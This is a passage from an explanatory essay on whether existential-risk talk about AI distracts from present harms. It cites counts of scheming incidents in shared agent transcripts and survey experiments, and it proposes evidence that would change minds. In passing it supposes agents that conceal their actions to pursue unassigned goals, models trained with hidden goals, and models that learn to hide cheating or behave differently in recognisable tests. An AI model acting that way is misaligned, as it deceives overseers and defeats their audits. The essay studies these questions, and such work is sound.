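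The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 698 scheming-related incidents among more than 180,000 transcripts that users shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. Reports rose 4.9-fold over the period, according to OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*. People tend to post strange behaviour, and many more people now use agents, so neither the total nor the rise can be converted into a rate. Together these collections are good evidence that small-scale versions of exotic failures occur outside laboratories, though they are a poor guide to how often.

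### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

The complaint that existential risk distracts people from present harms is a causal claim, so researchers can test it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks it into steps. One step is critics' claim that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment. Even if investment rose, ChatGPT's popularity may have caused both the investment and the worry, and more investment wouldn't necessarily leave less attention for present harms.

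*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants, who saw news headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophic risks but no less worried about present harms. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones.

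This is strong evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry about AI. We can infer little from it about institutions, which do have fixed budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A legislature that spends a month on rules for superintelligence has a month less for facial recognition, whatever its voters think. Reading a headline in a survey is also different from seeing years of news coverage.

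### What evidence would change minds

People who put present harms first should give more weight to misalignment if investigators find an agent in ordinary use that has long concealed its actions to pursue a goal nobody gave it. Less dramatic evidence could come from tests in which researchers deliberately train a model to have a hidden goal and ask independent auditors to find it. If good auditors regularly failed, the small-scale trials Narayanan and Kapoor rely on would offer much less protection than they expect.

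People who put misalignment first should become less worried if auditors reliably found misaligned goals, and if agents did consequential work for years and people noticed any failures early. A falling cheating rate would be weaker evidence, because the measured rate would also fall if models learned to hide their cheating. It would be more convincing if the rate also fell in tests that models couldn't distinguish from real work.

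The dispute about distraction lacks mostly financial data. A study comparing grants, research staff and legislative time before and after 2023, when existential risk became a prominent political topic, could show whether work on present harms lost resources. Testing Kasirzadeh's hypothesis would require repeated measurements of resilience, such as how quickly public services recover from disruption. If resilience held steady while AI incidents multiplied, it would be hard to argue that the harms were accumulating towards a collapse.
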